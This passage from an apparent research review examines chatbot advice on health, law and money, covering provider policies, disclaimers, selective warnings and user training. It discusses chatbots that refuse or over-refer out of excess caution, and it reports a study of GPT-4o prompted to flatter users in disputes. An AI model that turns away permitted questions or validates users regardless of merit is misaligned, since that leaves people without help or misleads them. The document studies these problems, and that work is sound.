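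A model's confidence is also harder to measure in ordinary prose than on a multiple-choice test. One method is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. This would have exposed the guesses about Kalai's birthday, because the model gave three different dates. But it would miss a rule that the model has learned wrongly and repeats every time, or a deadline that every answer leaves out.

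Withholding answers would probably affect people with unusual questions most, because models get those questions wrong most often. Someone who owns property in two countries, for example, may need more help than most people but get less. A reply that identifies the uncertain point ("the rules on the foreign property may change this") at least gives them something to ask an adviser.

### What providers do now

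OpenAI's rules on professional advice apply mainly to its business customers. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid building or offering tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. A company that sells a chatbot for tenants must comply, but the wording doesn't cover a tenant who asks ChatGPT about their own lease.

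The previous version, from October 2025, was broader. It barred anyone from using the tools to provide such advice without a professional's involvement, and gave law and medicine as examples. After rumors spread that ChatGPT would stop discussing those subjects, OpenAI said the model's behavior had not changed, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*. In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson interpreted the change as an attempt to limit liability and noted that users could still ask for such advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that Google and Anthropic also use their terms to shift responsibility to users. In safety engineers' hierarchy of controls, a rule like this is an administrative control because it depends on people knowing and following it.

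The November policies also prohibit automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as law, medicine, housing and credit. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes its changes on high-stakes uses as clarifications. The policies do not require the reviewer to be qualified, so a self-represented plaintiff who skims an AI-generated brief before an agent files it might satisfy the rule without being able to spot an invented case.

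Rules for the model's own behavior, which OpenAI publishes in a document called the Model Spec, come closer to a built-in limit. The February 2025 version included the rule "Provide information without giving regulated advice", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. It also included asking clarifying questions and expressing uncertainty, but only as guidelines. Scott Winters' complaint alleges that a few months later, ChatGPT diagnosed the cause of his dizziness and advised him on treatment. If the complaint quotes those conversations accurately, the written rule did not reliably control the model.

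OpenAI also tried to set limits by creating a separate health product. Its January 2026 announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, said the product would "support, not replace" medical care and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. At first, users had to go to a separate space within ChatGPT to get its full benefit. More than 70% of early testers kept discussing their health in the main chat, Fierce Healthcare reports, so when OpenAI opened the feature to U.S. users in July, it let them use their connected records in any conversation. Safeguards only in the health section would have missed most of these testers, who weren't trying to evade anything. Engadget's *OpenAI once again makes the case for giving ChatGPT your health records* points out that the product's stated purpose doesn't stop anyone from asking it for direct advice.

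Providers can also withdraw or correct a feature after someone exposes its errors. The Grok-built applications went offline after a security firm reported them. OpenAI adopted official voting data four months after auditors tested chatbots on election rules, although the audit may not have been the reason. Winters has asked a court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe. Such corrections help later users, but only with errors that someone noticed and reported.

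### The case against caution

A chatbot that refuses medical questions by telling everyone to see a doctor is least useful to people who asked it because they couldn't see one. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) describes a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* arguing that patients' growing reliance on chatbots reflects failures in access to care. KFF has found that lower-income adults are more likely than others to give cost and access as reasons for turning to AI or social media for health information.

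A narrower limit avoids much of this problem. A chatbot that declines to write a schedule for stopping a drug can still explain the risks, suggest a free call to a pharmacist and draft the message to the doctor. Many people seem to want this division of labor. In the Pew survey cited by Tanatarova, about 78% of Americans were open to AI that translates information for patients, while patients generally still wanted a trained person to make the diagnosis. In law, a chatbot could decline to supply case citations it has not found in a database and still explain what a court order requires and when the reply is due.

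People whom a chatbot turns away may also go to worse sources, but the evidence on this is mixed. In the Oxford trial, people who used search engines and trusted websites named relevant conditions more often than those who used 2024 chatbots. But in a 2015 review cited by Breda and colleagues, online symptom checkers listed the right diagnosis first in only 34% of evaluations. A refusal probably does little harm to someone who can find and understand a health service's website, but it may do a lot of harm to someone whose alternative is to ask a friend. A refusal should therefore include a link or phone number that the person can use for free.

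Too much caution about emergencies does a different kind of harm, partly to other patients. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI. Breda and colleagues cite research in which close to 20% of health conversations with AI involved assessing symptoms or discussing a condition. As a rough illustration, suppose 60 million people a week each describe one set of symptoms and 1% of them, or 600,000, have an emergency. The table shows what happens if the chatbot refers 99% of the emergencies.

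| Non-emergencies correctly kept out of emergency care | Real emergencies referred | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 594,000 | 594,000 |
| 95% | 594,000 | 2,970,000 |

Even with OpenAI's reported accuracy, half of the referrals would be needless, and at 95% accuracy there would be five needless referrals for every real emergency. There would be fewer extra hospital visits than needless referrals, because many people would ignore the advice and some would have gone anyway. Users in the Oxford trial tended to choose less urgent care than doctors recommended, which also makes a surge in patients less likely. But frequent false alarms could lead people to ignore correct warnings.

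Missing a heart attack is far worse than an unnecessary trip to the hospital, so some needless referrals are acceptable. A chatbot can reduce them by recommending options between home care and the emergency department, such as a nurse line or a same-day appointment, where these exist. Making a model more or less cautious tends to reduce one error but increase the other. Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar tradeoff in *AcuityBench*, where it raised fewer false alarms in conversation but under-triaged more patients. Asking about danger signs before advising could reduce both errors, because the answers help distinguish a sudden, severe headache from an ordinary migraine. SymptomAI did not test this, and a test would need a trial that records where people sought care and whether they needed it.

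## Warnings and disclaimers

A warning doesn't change a chatbot's answer, so it helps only if the reader treats that answer differently. Chatbots now rarely include warnings in medical answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, 2025) sent 500 medical questions based on common web searches to 17 language models, three times each. They counted only explicit statements about the model's limits, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The share of replies with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

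The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the yearly averages compare different sets of companies. But the rate also fell among OpenAI's models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo used disclaimers unevenly, including them in 80.7% of its replies about mental health but 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can poison someone. The researchers used developer interfaces, so they did not count the standing notice in the app that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

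Unlike a disclaimer, which describes the chatbot, a referral gives the reader something to do, such as seeing a doctor this week. Referrals are still very common. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) reports a test at the Charité hospital in Berlin, in which four models answered 227 real patients' questions about undiagnosed symptoms. Of the 908 replies, 97% advised seeing a professional, at least if the symptoms continued or got worse. Sharma and colleagues, who deliberately didn't count such advice as a disclaimer, found no disclaimers in Grok 3's replies, but in the Berlin test 89% of the same model's replies told the patient outright to see a professional. The Berlin team graded each reply by its strongest element, so its results don't show how many replies also contained a disclaimer.

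All four models gave firmer referrals when the case was more urgent, but they gave most people the plain advice to see a doctor whether or not they needed it. A physician and a psychologist had judged 77 of the questions to be low-urgency, meaning that online advice was enough at first. The published counts imply that GPT-4o still told at least 52 of those 77 patients to see a professional. It was more selective with urgent referrals, giving only two of its 23 in low-urgency cases, but at most 21 of the 40 high-urgency patients received one. These counts are approximate because GPT-4o also did the grading, and for some models its grades agreed only moderately with those of two doctors.

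### Why a notice on every answer can't single out the wrong ones

Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong and displays the same warning beside all of them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the amount a reader should learn from the warning:

odds that the answer is wrong, after seeing the warning = odds before × P(warning if wrong) ÷ P(warning if right)

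The warning accompanies every answer, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9. Someone who thought chatbots never made mistakes could learn from the warning that they do, but they would then have equal reason to doubt every answer.

The table uses invented numbers to show the consequences for 1,000 answers. Without a warning, the reader accepts 95% of all answers. A generic warning lowers this to 80% for right and wrong answers alike. The last row uses the earlier example in which 200 doubtful answers, 60 of them wrong, were withheld, but now shows those answers with a warning. The reader accepts 20% of the marked answers and 95% of the others, for a total of 800, the same as with the generic warning.

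| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 95 | 45 |
| Same warning on every answer | 80 | 180 |
| Warning on the 200 least certain answers | 50 | 150 |

The generic warning lowers overreliance from 95% to 80% but raises underreliance from 5% to 20%, so the reader accepts 15 fewer wrong answers and rejects 135 more right ones. The reader rejects nine more right answers for every wrong one avoided, which matches the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If the chatbot were right 98% of the time, the ratio would be 49 to one, so as the model improves, a generic warning makes the reader reject more right answers for each error avoided.

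The selective warning does better on both counts with the same overall amount of doubt. A marked answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, and an unmarked one has a 5% chance.

The calculation assumes that a doubtful reader rejects the answer. A reader who checks it instead loses only the time the check takes. The calculation also assumes that the reader has no other way to tell good answers from bad. A generic warning contains no information about a particular answer, but it might prompt readers to use what they already know, so it should work best when they could spot the error if they tried.

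### Errors that readers can spot

The best evidence on generic warnings fits this prediction. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people 18 answers each, written by GPT-3.5. Six were true, six contained a subtle fabrication and six a gross one. In one of the gross fabrications, the model changed "white" to "a brilliant shade of neon green" and said that space agencies kept the color secret. For half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

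| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle fabrications judged inaccurate | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Gross fabrications judged inaccurate | 48.4% | 57.4% |
| Average accuracy rating of true answers, out of 5 | 3.98 | 4.00 |

The warning made people more suspicious of false answers without lowering their trust in true ones. They still let more than two-thirds of the subtle fabrications pass without marking them as inaccurate. Nor did the warning reduce how often they liked or shared false answers. The researchers point out that motivation can't improve detection unless people also have some ability or prior knowledge. The participants were fairly well educated, and the questions avoided obscure subjects. Participants also had to rate the accuracy of every answer, which people at home seldom stop to do.

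*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested a generic warning on two tasks that differ in how easily people can check GPT-4o's advice. In 2024, 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two photographed jars. They answered each question first without advice, then again after seeing it. The researchers had prepared both good and bad advice in advance.

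One group saw the advice on its own, and three groups saw it with a change. In the disclaimer group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Another group saw the advice with words the model had given low probability highlighted in red or pink. For the last group, the advice argued for an answer without stating it, so participants had to work out which answer it supported. The table gives the results for the logic questions, excluding cases where the participant already agreed with the advice.

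| Form of the advice | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 56% | 34% |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer only implied | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and implied answers reduced overreliance the most, but people who saw them also rejected more of the right advice. That increase could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer group did better on both measures. To combine the measures, Bo and colleagues divided the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means people followed both equally often. The disclaimer raised the ratio from 1.17 to 1.62.

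The disclaimer did not help with the jars. When the researchers counted people as following the advice if they moved more than halfway toward it, the disclaimer lowered overreliance from 61% to 53% but raised underreliance from 20% to 26%. The rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice hardly changed, from 1.32 to 1.38. Bayes' rule predicts roughly this trade when a warning brings no useful knowledge to mind. Someone who doubts an argument about logic can reread it and find the flaw, but can't check an estimate of the beans in a jar by counting them, because some are hidden. Bo and colleagues offer another explanation, that the longer advice about the jars led some people to adopt it as a shortcut and others to ignore it.

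The success on the logic questions may also be a fluke. The researchers compared the ratio with the advice-only group's 12 times, across three changes to the advice and several ways of scoring the jars, and only this comparison was statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.04). One such result in 12 comparisons could easily arise by chance.

### People who already distrust the advice

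A warning can do little to reduce trust that is already low. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 fourth-year medical students chose between two possible diagnoses in each of three cases. After each choice, they read an argument for the other diagnosis, attributed to ChatGPT, and could change their answer. Half of the students also saw a prominent copy of ChatGPT's own warning.

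Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it. The estimate of the warning's effect is imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval runs from less than half the odds of changing to more than twice the odds. The students gave the advice about half as much weight as people did in an earlier analysis of many similar experiments, and the researchers suggest that their trust was already almost as low as it could go. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who didn't see it. This difference could be due to chance, but a warning might affect how people think about advice even when it doesn't affect their choice.

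Medical students know much more about medicine than most people who ask ChatGPT about a symptom. The students also chose a diagnosis before seeing the advice, which can make people rely on it less. Answering first can't be the whole explanation, because the participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment did the same and still accepted 56% of the wrong advice on logic. The students' confidence in their training probably explains more of the difference.

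The design of the cases also limited how much the warning could help. Kıyak and colleagues deliberately made each case ambiguous by including signs of both diagnoses, so a student who became more careful would have found no clear error. By contrast, participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues had no special expertise but often knew enough to recognize a false answer once they looked for one.

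A patient asking about an unfamiliar drug may trust the chatbot far more than the medical students did, so a warning could lower that trust. But the patient lacks the knowledge that helped people recognize neon green as a fabrication, so the warning would probably make them doubt good and bad answers alike.

None of these experiments tested what happens after months of use. Bo and colleagues showed their participants the disclaimer four times, and they warn that people may learn to ignore it, as hospital staff learn to ignore frequent false alarms. Warnings are therefore likely to affect everyday users less than they affected participants in the experiments.

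### Opinions that change more than decisions

People can think less of a chatbot after a warning and still come away with the view it encouraged. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* with 2,610 people who had been in a dispute, for instance over excluding someone. Each discussed it with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behavior as reasonable and justified. Researchers call such flattering agreement sycophancy.

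Three groups saw a banner above the chat, and a fourth saw none. One banner stated only that the chatbot was AI. Another added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest banner included this sentence and another about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The table gives the effects of the other two labels, measured as the difference in ratings from the group without a label, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of people's ratings). The researchers set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

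| Outcome | Label about agreement | Label about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Belief that the chatbot was objective | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they themselves had been right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The effects on people's opinions of the chatbot were statistically significant, and the effects on their view of the dispute were not. But −0.09 is only slightly smaller than −0.11, so the contrast between opinion and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The confidence intervals for people's belief that they had been right extend to about −0.20, so a small benefit is still possible. The strongest label's result for willingness to apologize or make amends is clearer, because its interval ends at +0.09, which rules out a benefit as large as 0.15.

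Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and neither label reduced that feeling. People may also accept that a bias affects others but not themselves. Each label also stayed the same whether or not the chatbot's agreement was deserved, so it couldn't help anyone tell which comments were flattery. It is uncertain whether the result applies to factual errors, because people want to believe they behaved well, but few have a reason to want the wrong dose of medicine.

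There is some evidence of the same pattern with false information. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that companies that display disclaimers usually advertise the same products as reliable, which may cancel some of the doubt the disclaimers create.

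People's reports of whether a warning influenced them are a poor substitute for observing what they do. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people rate short passages on medicine, finance and AI with a disclaimer in small type, in bold, in a banner at the top or not at all. Placement made no significant difference to how much influence they reported. But when there was no disclaimer, they still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.26 for the banner. The ratings therefore show little about how real disclaimers influence people, and the sample was also small and highly educated.

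### Disclaimers that point to a doctor

A disclaimer may work better if it reminds people of an action they could take. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021), 32 people read four questions about medicines aloud to simulated voice assistants. All the advice they received was potentially harmful. For example, an assistant suggested aspirin and similar painkillers for a headache to someone who had said they took a blood thinner. In half of the trials, the assistant added that its information was no substitute for a doctor's advice.

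Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 trials (30%) in which a spoken disclaimer followed the advice, and in 4 of the 64 (6%) without one. A spoken disclaimer is harder to miss than a line of small print. But in the 15 additional trials, participants might otherwise have looked for more information, so the result doesn't establish that the disclaimer made people less likely to follow the harmful advice. Participants said they would follow it in 42% of all the trials. They were also imagining the problem, and didn't have to find a doctor or pay for one.

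In interviews afterward, several participants predicted that they would stop taking the disclaimer seriously if they heard it every time. Others found that the disclaimer, though intended to create doubt, made the assistant seem more trustworthy. One explained that "real companies always have a disclaimer".

In a more recent survey, *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people planned to seek a second opinion. The survey asked 115 people about 15 short exchanges with a health chatbot. Among the answers with a disclaimer, the share who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50.4% for accurate advice about a rash to 88.7% for an answer that told the user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous". People were probably reacting to the quality of the advice. The survey can't isolate the effect of the disclaimer because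 the researchers did not show the same answer with and without one.

### Warnings about particular weaknesses

A warning can help people tell right answers from wrong ones if it appears more often with the wrong ones. In an earlier example, a chatbot was right 95% of the time overall, but it got 41% of unusual questions wrong, and those questions were a tenth of the total. A warning shown only on unusual questions would appear with 82% of the chatbot's wrong answers and about 6% of its right ones. An answer without the warning would have a 1% chance of being wrong.

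Blanchard and colleagues call the evidence for targeted warnings promising but limited. They summarize a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues in which people used AI on tasks in three fields, with or without a description of where the system tended to fail. The descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately, but the study did not test patients or tenants using a chatbot.

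People are unlikely to discover all of a system's weaknesses on their own. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people could use an AI system to produce diagrams, and the researchers made it fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People used it less when they saw more errors, but failures on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than failures on hard ones, although an easy failure might seem more alarming. Participants could see when a diagram was wrong. When errors stay hidden, as they often do in tax advice, users need the provider or an independent tester to tell them where the chatbot fails.

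A useful warning has to separate reliable answers from unreliable ones, and some obvious ways of doing this work poorly. Models failed 46% of even the easiest questions in Saturn's finance test, so a warning shown only on hard questions would leave users with nearly even odds of a failure when no warning appeared. Medical chatbots could warn about drug doses or unusual conditions, but only if testers had found that errors were concentrated there.

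The user also has to recognize that the warning applies to them. The warning "Less reliable on complex legal matters" is little help to someone who doesn't know that their inheritance is complex. A warning like "This may be wrong if any of the property is in another country" refers to a fact they know. The chatbot could also ask where the property is and show the warning only to people who need it.

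In Bo and colleagues' experiment, highlighting specific words didn't significantly improve people's judgment. One likely reason is that the highlighting marked uncertain words rather than uncertain claims. A model may give a word low probability because several synonyms would fit equally well, and it may give high probability to every word of a false statement. The researchers didn't tell participants how they had chosen the colored words, and participants rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the plain version. Marking a whole claim, such as the deadline in an answer about contesting a will, would give the reader something definite to check.

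A warning that appears only sometimes can make the other answers look safer than they are. Bickmore and colleagues saw something like this when they had voice assistants repeat each question before answering, with half of the repetitions garbled as if the assistant had misheard. Participants said they would follow the harmful advice in 21 trials after a garbled repetition and in 33 after a correct one. The garbled repetition worked as a warning about that answer, but the correct one gave people confidence in advice that was just as dangerous. The evidence for this difference is weak, since the reported test statistic gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.08. The selective warning in the first table would leave 40 wrong answers unmarked, and a user who took the absence of a mark as approval might accept all of them.

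Like a refusal, a warning should include a step that the user can take. "Ask a pharmacist before combining these two drugs" is more useful than "this answer may be inaccurate" because the reader can act on it without knowing which part of the answer is wrong. Warnings also have to be fairly rare, or people will stop paying attention to them. Advice to see a doctor is specific in principle, but it becomes another generic warning if a chatbot gives it to most people with minor complaints.

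A list of weaknesses goes out of date when the model changes. A warning based on the voting errors that auditors found in June 2026 might now steer people away from correct answers, and a user who trusted an old list would not expect a new version's errors. The provider would need to retest each new version and update the warnings.

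## Training the users

Training could give people skills they can apply to every answer, including those without a warning. It can teach how models work, habits of checking answers, or the subject of the question. The table shows how each kind of training would help a parent whose chatbot has suggested a dose suited to a child older than theirs.

| What the parent has learned | How it helps | What it leaves undone |
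|---|---|---|
| How models work: a guess can sound as fluent as a fact | The parent suspects that the dose might be wrong | The parent can't tell whether it is wrong |
| Habits of checking: compare important numbers with another source | The parent reads the leaflet in the box | The parent still has to understand the leaflet |
| The subject: children's doses depend on weight | The parent notices that the chatbot never asked for the weight | The parent may still not know the right dose |

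Knowing how models work can help users judge whether an answer is worth checking. Good habits make checking easier, and subject knowledge makes it more likely to succeed. Unless an answer contradicts itself, users need subject knowledge to catch an error just by reading. Most of the trials taught how models work or how to question them, probably because the same lesson applies to every subject.

### Lessons on how models work

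In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a short lesson about ChatGPT with 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. Nineteen spent about four minutes reading how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a brief general introduction. Immediately afterward, all the students worked on eight math puzzles, each with a recommendation from GPT-4o, and half of the recommendations were wrong.

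| | Brief introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right recommendations rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Only the increase in rejected right answers was statistically significant. The paper's title is too strong for such a small sample, because the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the change in overreliance from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake, but point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT.

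The lesson taught students about ChatGPT but didn't help them with the math, and those who rejected a wrong recommendation usually still got the puzzle wrong. Across both groups, students rejected wrong recommendations 69 times and then solved the puzzle in 22 of those cases (32%). Guessing among the four options would have given 25%.

A longer and more active lesson did change behavior, though in a different kind of test. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a 15-minute tutorial called LLMimic, in which people play the part of a model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and pick the reply that would earn the higher reward. Of 274 U.S. adults, 141 took the tutorial and 133 watched a video on the history of AI. In the same session, with no real money involved, each person dealt with an AI agent that asked for a charity donation, asked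 for money without a specific cause, or recommended certain hotels.

The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial, although the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval from 1% to 66% lower). Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal and the hotel recommendation, which the researchers classed as ethical. The tutorial made people harder to influence, but the experiment did not test whether they could spot a false statement. Participants did show some signs of discernment. Among those who agreed to pay, people who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity on average and less to the agent without a cause, but these comparisons leave out everyone who refused.

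*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports the largest of the 2026 trials, two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Everyone talked with a model instructed to change their mind on a political topic. Some first read a lesson of a few sentences, which explained that models can make honest mistakes, but that people can also prompt them to persuade and to present only one side.

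This notice reduced the change in people's opinions by about 48%, or roughly two points on a 100-point scale, without significantly lowering their trust in AI generally. The result is encouraging for political persuasion, where knowing about a hidden motive gives people a reason to resist. It is less relevant when a chatbot gets a filing deadline wrong, because such errors usually have no motive behind them. Orchinik and Rand caution that the effect may differ for factual beliefs.

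### Teaching a model's particular weaknesses

General facts about models don't tell users which questions to worry about. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, examined whether people could instead learn the kinds of question that a particular model gets wrong. They use two measures to decide whether a kind of question is worth teaching:

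coverage = wrong answers of this kind ÷ all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers of this kind ÷ right answers of this kind

In the earlier example of a chatbot that struggles with unusual questions, 50 of every 1,000 answers are wrong. Unusual questions account for 41 of those wrong answers and 59 of the right ones, so their coverage is 41/50, or 82%, and their error ratio is 41/59, or about 0.7. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, which means that at least a third of the answers are wrong, so this weakness would be well worth teaching to users.

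Real errors can be more scattered. On a set of school math problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five kinds of problem above the minimum, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%, so a user who had learned about it would still have had no warning of almost 90% of the model's errors. If the same is true of other subjects, this training will become less useful as models improve.

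The researchers then asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 Turbo for each of 20 questions, taught them its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen became better at anticipating its failures. But the researchers had no untrained group for comparison, used the same questions both times, and recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Some participants also applied the lesson to the wrong questions. On moral scenarios, their accuracy at predicting failures fell from 64% to 12%.

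In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, similar teaching did not help people answer more questions correctly when they used a language model. The two results are compatible, because people can recognize that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one.

### Habits of questioning and checking

For *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) taught a two-hour workshop at a French middle school, where pupils aged about 13 to 15 learned how models fail and practiced judging and revising requests. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested request, and half of the suggestions left out information that the chatbot needed.

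| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used an incomplete request as suggested | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using one | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

These habits address a real problem, since about half of the conversations that Bean and colleagues read in the Oxford trial began with an incomplete message. However, the workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against other sources, and the researchers did not measure whether pupils did so. The pupils also had the school problem on paper, so they could see what their request left out, whereas a patient may not know which symptoms to include.

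Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to groups according to their timetables, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, so they dropped out of the analysis. The comparison group had only one session to attend and lost nobody this way. If the absent pupils were weaker than average, the table makes the workshop look more effective than it was.

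Adults who learned to guard against a chatbot's tendency to agree with them benefited less. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items for survival with GPT-4o's help. The participants' average age was 50, and they had little chatbot experience. Everyone watched a short video about AI and its tendency to agree. Then 28 learned to write clear requests, and the other 32 learned to leave out their own assumptions, ask for criticism and request evidence.

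In the rankings that followed, the special training made GPT-4o less likely to repeat a user's wrong item in the same position. But GPT-4o repeated about as many wrong items overall, and users' final rankings improved no more than in the comparison group. Both groups had some training, so the trial can't show how either would have compared with untrained people.

People who started with better rankings got better advice from GPT-4o and finished with better rankings. Knowing the subject can therefore help users before they have an answer to judge, because it improves what they tell the chatbot.

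### Doctors with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. The trial studied *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. It is a hard test of training because the participants knew both medicine and the tool. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write requests and how to evaluate the output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

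Physicians who received only error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average over six cases, and the flawed recommendations appeared in only three. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the drop there was about 28 points. Physicians could choose whether to consult GPT-4o, and about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

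The trial does not measure the effect of the course, because it had no untrained group. Untrained physicians might have lost more than 14 points, or about the same. The same problem affects a more favorable claim. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a summary of a talk at a Saudi university, credits an AI literacy course with raising diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points. But according to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all 60 physicians in the trial the summary appears to refer to had taken the training, so the gain more likely came from having the model to consult.

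The result is a reason not to rely on a course about AI as the main protection for people without medical knowledge. If doctors with 20 hours of training can still be misled by a wrong recommendation, a short lesson is unlikely to protect a patient, who is far less likely to recognize the error. Patients would not necessarily lose more points than the doctors did, because they would start from a much lower score. Their task is also different, since they mostly need to decide whether and how soon to seek care. A patient who learned to call a nurse line whenever a chatbot advised waiting could avoid some harm without diagnosing anything.

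An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that subject knowledge offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
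|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, the most experienced radiologists resisted the suggestion more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The system was simulated and gave a category without an explanation, so the percentages may not apply to chatbots.

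A short course can't supply years of experience, but users can catch many everyday errors with less knowledge. For example, a parent needs to know only that a child's dose depends on weight, and a plaintiff that court cases can be looked up for free. Teaching such facts might help users more than explaining how models predict words. These trials didn't test that kind of teaching, and someone would have to choose the facts for each subject.

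### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers measure knowledge in some trials and behavior in others. The Estonian students who read the full lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they did not take longer over their decisions or accept significantly fewer wrong answers. LLMimic raised self-reported AI literacy from 51.4 to 55.2 points out of 70, but people's literacy scores did not predict whether the agent persuaded them. The French pupils' opinions of their own abilities did not predict how they handled the chatbot either. Higher literacy scores alone are therefore not enough evidence that a course makes its graduates safer.

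In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, people with higher AI literacy checked more. Literacy had no significant direct link with harmful overreliance once the researchers accounted for checking and similar behavior, but it may still help by leading people to check more. However, the researchers did not assign people to different levels of literacy, and people who know more about AI may be more careful for other reasons.

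Knowledge of AI may also affect how people respond to warnings. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about the risks of using chatbots for health information lowered trust overall. People who had done well on a test of AI knowledge also became more confident about their decisions, although this does not prove that their decisions were better. Those who had done badly lost more trust and gained no confidence.

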